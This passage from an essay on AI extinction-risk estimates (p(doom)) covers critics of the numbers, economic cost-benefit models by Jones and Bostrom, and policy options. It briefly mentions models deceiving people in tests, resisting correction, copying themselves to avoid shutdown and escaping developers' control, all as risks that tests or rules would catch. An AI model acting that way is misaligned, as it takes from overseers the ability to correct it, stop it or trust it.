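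Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They object to governments relying on estimates of the probability of AI doom, though they accept that the evidence could in theory improve.

### The argument over the number in autumn 2026

Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" brought this dispute to a much wider audience. Within a week, the software engineer Jake Gold asked AI company employees to stop giving such figures. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, the public assumes that an expert has estimated it from evidence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could use earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, but nobody has anything comparable for extinction by AI. Gold does not object to warnings about AI unless they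 include an invented number.

His point about how the public hears the number is a good one. But if Hubinger had left the number out, readers would have learned only that AI "could kill all humans", which someone can believe while putting the chance at one in a million. Hubinger might have helped them more by also explaining how he arrived at the figure and how far off it could be.

The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) was blunter, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, she contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of records. Without data, she argues, the public can only go by a speaker's reputation, and combining many experts' hunches produces one more hunch. She would rather people looked at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reported harms and near misses,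 such as a driverless car hitting a child. These are real events, though she acknowledges that the collection is very incomplete. Hubinger's forecast stated both an outcome and a period, but within a week Shendruk had misreported the period, giving the deadline as 2030 when he had said within the next decade.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted such numbers for much longer. He wrote in an earlier essay that a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for some catastrophe is essentially a readout of the assessor's confidence, since nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the results. In September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate, with money staked on an audience vote. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that debates reward clever retorts and their outcomes depend on who attends, and that people who value bets should bet on "verifiable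 predictions, not audience persuasion".

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's own statements about AI. In 2022 Alexander and Pinker disagreed about whether larger language models would still fail at sums such as adding one trophy to two, and by Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that they would. GPT-4 could do such sums, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2023 Pinker also doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

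These were the verifiable predictions Pinker had asked for, and the results went against him. That is a reason to discount his views on how capable AI will become, but it matters less to whether a very capable AI would kill anyone, because neither man has a record of predictions on that question.

In November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker noted that Alexander had put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. He remarked that this was higher than the probability a prediction market gave to Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Pinker meant the comparison to sound absurd, and to many readers it will. But he could make it only because Alexander had stated a number, and allowing such comparisons is the advantage Alexander claims for numbers. Unlike Alexander's undated forecast, the one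 about Rubio can be checked in 2028, when the bets are settled.

Gowers has similar doubts but reached a different conclusion, and has joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced just after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers reasons that lowering the probability of extinction by even 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. No one could confirm that the institute had achieved this, because neither the probability of extinction with its work nor the probability without it can be checked. Gowers decided to help less because of the exact figure than because he thinks the risk is not negligible and mathematicians might reduce it.

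Harford, an economist, is more interested in what people use forecasts for. Some are small talk, some attract attention and some build reputations. After correctly predicting a death at the court of Louis XI, an astrologer used another forecast to escape execution, saying that he would die three days before the king. Harford also tells of planners at a computer manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would meet it with mainframes, which the company sold, or with laptops and games consoles. A perfectly accurate p(doom) might be just as unhelpful if it gave no idea of what would go wrong. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start the conversations needed about AI.

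Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is among the highest, partly agrees with him. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", and that people with the same figure may expect completely different outcomes. He would rather ask people which policy they think would be just enough to prevent extinction. Commenters object that this question is also hard to answer, because it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy or how much remaining risk is acceptable.

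### Predictions that can fail

Critics and defenders of p(doom) mostly agree that people should make more predictions about events they will live to see. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, because a good record on such questions is evidence of skill at the next one. But the questions need careful wording. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it has little bearing on anything a government should care about. They would prefer forecasts of changes in employment or of military spending on AI, which are harder to define but matter more.

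Cosmos Institute looks to laboratory experiments for predictions that can be tested. Safety researchers already predict that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive, or that models beyond a certain level of ability will resist correction, and they can run an experiment that proves them wrong. A forecast like Amodei's, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, can also be proved wrong, but on a larger scale.

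Disasters smaller than extinction can also be counted. Tetlock helped set up the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of humanity. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. He likes the project because people can observe the smaller losses, which may reveal something about the larger ones.

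That resembles the method astronomers use for asteroids, but it may not work as well. Pinker warned in his earlier essay that the records of wars and cyberattacks are too scattered at the extreme end to support such an estimate. AI raises a further doubt, because some losses are much better evidence than others. We would learn more about whether a superintelligence would seek power from an AI that escaped its developers' control and did a billion pounds of damage than from a thousand deaths caused by faulty medical software. Forecasters should therefore record how each loss came about as well as its size.

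*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. An AI system can also answer 100,000 questions, far more than a person could, provided that somebody writes them and records the results. Researchers could then find out whether the system generally exaggerates small probabilities, but not whether its skill extends to predicting extinction. Alexander says that researchers now need to find out how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary.

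One of his examples is the conditional forecast, the kind a government most needs. A forecaster might say that a serious AI accident by 2030 is 5% likely if Congress passes a certain law and 15% likely if it doesn't. Congress will either pass the law or not, so nobody can ever score both figures. The difference between them may also not be an effect of the law, because Congress might pass it only after a scare that had already made companies more careful. Researchers can avoid both problems on a small scale by training two copies of the same model, one with a new safety method and one without, and scoring forecasts for each.

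## Making policy without a reliable number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even though nobody can check a p(doom). For other dangers to life, they usually calculate an expected value by multiplying the harm by its probability, then compare it with the cost of prevention. American agencies generally value a statistical life at about $10 million, so they will spend up to that much to prevent one death on average. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's output per head in the United States, which is about $86,000 (Gilson 2026).

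### How much prevention is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to spend each year on reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade. They care only about their own lives. In his central case, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

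| Change to the central case | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
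| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The amount worth spending to reduce the risk from AI is lower if the spending works very well, because less of it is enough, or if it works badly, because the money is better used elsewhere.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk evenly from between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, which partly reflects that choice of risks. In a third of the runs the best level was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Solving his equation for the central case shows that spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave extinction by 2050 a 1.1% chance, which would justify heavy spending, while superforecasters gave it 0.03%, which would justify none.

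According to Gilson, Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk from AI. The British fund for alignment research is about £15 million, or roughly 0.0005% of Britain's GDP. Jones's case for spending much more is strong if the money can make AI safer, but nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of research removes, a number that is as uncertain as p(doom) and gets far less attention.

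### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers when people should use a dangerous AI at all. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss of life from another year of AI is worth 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so it is worth continuing. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, and people should stop at once.

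How long people should keep running the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on their risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra wealth stops adding to well-being. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the stronger risk aversion that economists often assume (a coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

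The stronger assumption caps well-being. If today's level is 6, even infinite wealth raises it only to 7, so a person would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get that wealth. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

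| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For a risk-averse person, the cures promised in the utopia story matter far more than the wealth. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from more money, but a longer life can directly offset a chance of dying early.

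Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses and growth from other sources, and finds that both weaken the case for accepting high risks. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. Treating it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

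### The cost of waiting for cures

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a more extreme version of the medical argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

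(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Delaying AI is usually an option, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety improves. In most cases, he finds that the best delay is at most a few years. He favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system to study.

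Bostrom's model overestimates the deaths during a short delay roughly threefold because it makes the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate. With an average of 40 years of life remaining, that assumption means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75% of the world's population, or 170,000 deaths a day.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes no policy recommendation and counts only the interests of people now alive. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, which appears to be his, says he would not endorse this stance all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other things being equal, the model gives older people more reason to hurry, but Häggström, who is 58, fears that an AI catastrophe will kill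 him before he is 65.

### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. They argue that anyone who includes all the people who might ever live can count extinction as so great a loss that preventing it always comes first, however unlikely it is.

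Expected-value reasoning can go wrong even when the stakes are finite. Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a finite version of the problem, which Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Whenever Pascal doubts the promise, the mugger offers more, until he reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life and Pascal should, by his own arithmetic, hand over the wallet. A government that reasoned this way would have to obey whoever described the largest disaster.

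*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blog post, argues that the probabilities in the AI debate are far larger than those in a Pascal's wager. Its author asked people who work on AI safety how likely extinction is within ten years and heard 10%, 20%, 50% and even 99%. The author's own estimate is perhaps 1%, about the share of people with red hair. *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against risks as small as one in a million.

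A commenter on the first post objects that the tiny probability is instead the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. This is a fair criticism of anyone whose argument counts those people, but Jones's estimates give future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that a democratic government could not adopt the argument from the far future, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

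The reply is weaker against the complaint that the probabilities lack support. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would act if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would, even though 80% is a high probability. Warnings about AI have more evidence behind them, including tests in which models deceived people, but this evidence is not enough for a government to choose between estimates of 1% and 10%.

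### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, proposes that experts report how much they don't know. He borrows two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

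He illustrates them by asking how likely a star is on the next roll of a six-sided die, when you have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

- Belief is 1/6, because you know of one star among six faces.
- Probability is 1/3, if you assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have stars.

The middle answer, unlike Belief and Plausibility, depends on a guess about the hidden faces. Someone who thought each hidden face was equally likely to have a star or be blank would expect two and a half stars in all, and so give a probability of 5/12.

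For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, leaving ignorance out. He applies this to the 22 sceptics and worried experts who debated AI risk in 2023, whose initial medians were 0.1% and 25%. Those figures are 250 times apart, but the two groups could have had exactly the same Belief:

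| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005/0.5 = 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005/0.002 = 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the groups agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. More arguments for doom would do little to bring them together, so they would do better to discuss why the sceptics feel so reassured.

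Lohn made up these triplets to show what is possible. Nobody asked the participants for their Belief, but he thinks the reasons they gave suggest that their Belief differed. He admits that his measures are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable". They might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them.

He also admits that different ways of combining experts' estimates can produce very different and sometimes paradoxical results. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used.

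Even perfect answers would leave an official with a hard choice, because a Belief of 0.05% seems to justify doing nothing and a Plausibility of 99.85% seems to justify doing a great deal. Plausibility is also high for anything that nobody has investigated, so a government guided by it alone would again face the problem of Pascal's mugger. Lohn's two extra questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, are still worth asking. Asking them takes very little effort, and the answers would show an official what kind of research might settle the matter.

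### Which policies need a p(doom)

Some policies make sense at almost any p(doom), and others only at a high one. The table gives a rough break-even point for each, using illustrative costs. The first two rows are based on the lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each. The pause row includes deaths worldwide, and the last row uses Jones's limits for a risk aversion of 2.

| Policy | Assumed cost | Fall in extinction risk that would repay it |
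|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, outside testing and whistleblower protection | $1 billion | 0.00003 percentage points |
| Safety research at 1% of US GDP for a year | $310 billion | 0.009 points |
| A halt if a model fails a set test | Little, unless a model fails | Depends on what the test finds |
| A one-year pause | A year's delay to AI that would prevent half of all deaths | 0.4 points |
| A permanent ban | The loss of 10% annual growth | 5 points, or 29 if AI would also halve the death rate |

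On these assumptions, someone with a p(doom) of 1% should reject a permanent ban, since no policy can remove more risk than there is, and should support the pause only if it would remove at least about two-fifths of the danger. At 10%, the ban is worthwhile if AI would bring only wealth, but not if it would also halve the death rate.

Nobody could detect a fall of 0.00003 percentage points in the risk of extinction, so the ordinary harm that reporting and testing could prevent is a better justification for them. At a cost of a billion dollars, the value of 100 statistical lives, they would pay for themselves by preventing 100 deaths or one very damaging cyberattack, even if extinction were impossible. They also produce evidence. Regulators can learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong, outside testers can find problems a company missed or preferred not to look for, and employees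 with legal protection can reveal what the company hid from regulators and testers. California's SB 53 already requires some incident reports. Letting testers block a release would cost more, so the risk would have to be higher to justify it.

People with very different forecasts can agree in advance on rules that take effect when tests show that a model has a particular ability. For example, a government might require a halt if an outside evaluator found that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A sceptic who doesn't expect this to happen gives up little by accepting the rule, and a worried person can accept it because she thinks it will be needed.

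Bostrom models a similar rule. The decision-maker starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and tests the system repeatedly as researchers make it safer. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, so somebody still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The tests are also useless if the people in charge ignore a failure, and they may trigger a response too late if a dangerous ability appears suddenly or the system can hide it.

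The case for a pause or ban depends most on p(doom), and also on whether it would work. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret or military programmes, or let chips and algorithms improve so that AI capabilities jump suddenly when it ends. Supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill presumably accept those dangers, but if p(doom) is only 1%, a badly designed pause could easily add more risk than it removes.

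### Resilience or precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose resilience among the measures that would help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) quotes a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI.

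The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. The essay calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, so the protection is gone once a dangerous model leaks. Resilience spreads the defences across society, but it is harder to achieve because it needs competent everyday policymaking, and governments have been reluctant to pay for it. The essay warns that if they don't, they will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

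In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse. They also argue on democratic grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. On that view, a guess about the probability of doom is not a good enough reason to stop a company from publishing its model.

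The case for precaution is that if policymakers wait for a better reason to act, it may come too late. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* compares the demand for certainty with the arguments companies once made against acting on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It calls for heavy regulation of any technology that might plausibly kill everyone, and for a ban on deploying any advanced AI that nobody can verify is aligned. The ban would be very strict, since no developer can yet verify that a superintelligence is aligned.

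Environmental damage usually builds up in stages, so governments could still act on acid rain after a delay. Extinction allows no second attempt, which makes the case for early action stronger for AI. The main weakness of resilience is that it assumes somebody survives the harm and can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI would have to do its damage through ordinary weak points, such as insecure software, and that people can strengthen those now. This is persuasive if the AI is not much more capable than its opponents, but much less so if it could find weaknesses nobody had thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming.

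A government that is unsure who is right could start with what both sides accept. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. An AI-generated abstract in the bibliographic entry for Kapoor (2025) lists the measures the article supports: keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, transparency from developers, independent audits, a government able to track what is happening, and no unmonitored self-improvement by AI. The last measure goes well beyond disclosure, because somebody outside the company would have to watch how it uses its models to build the next ones.
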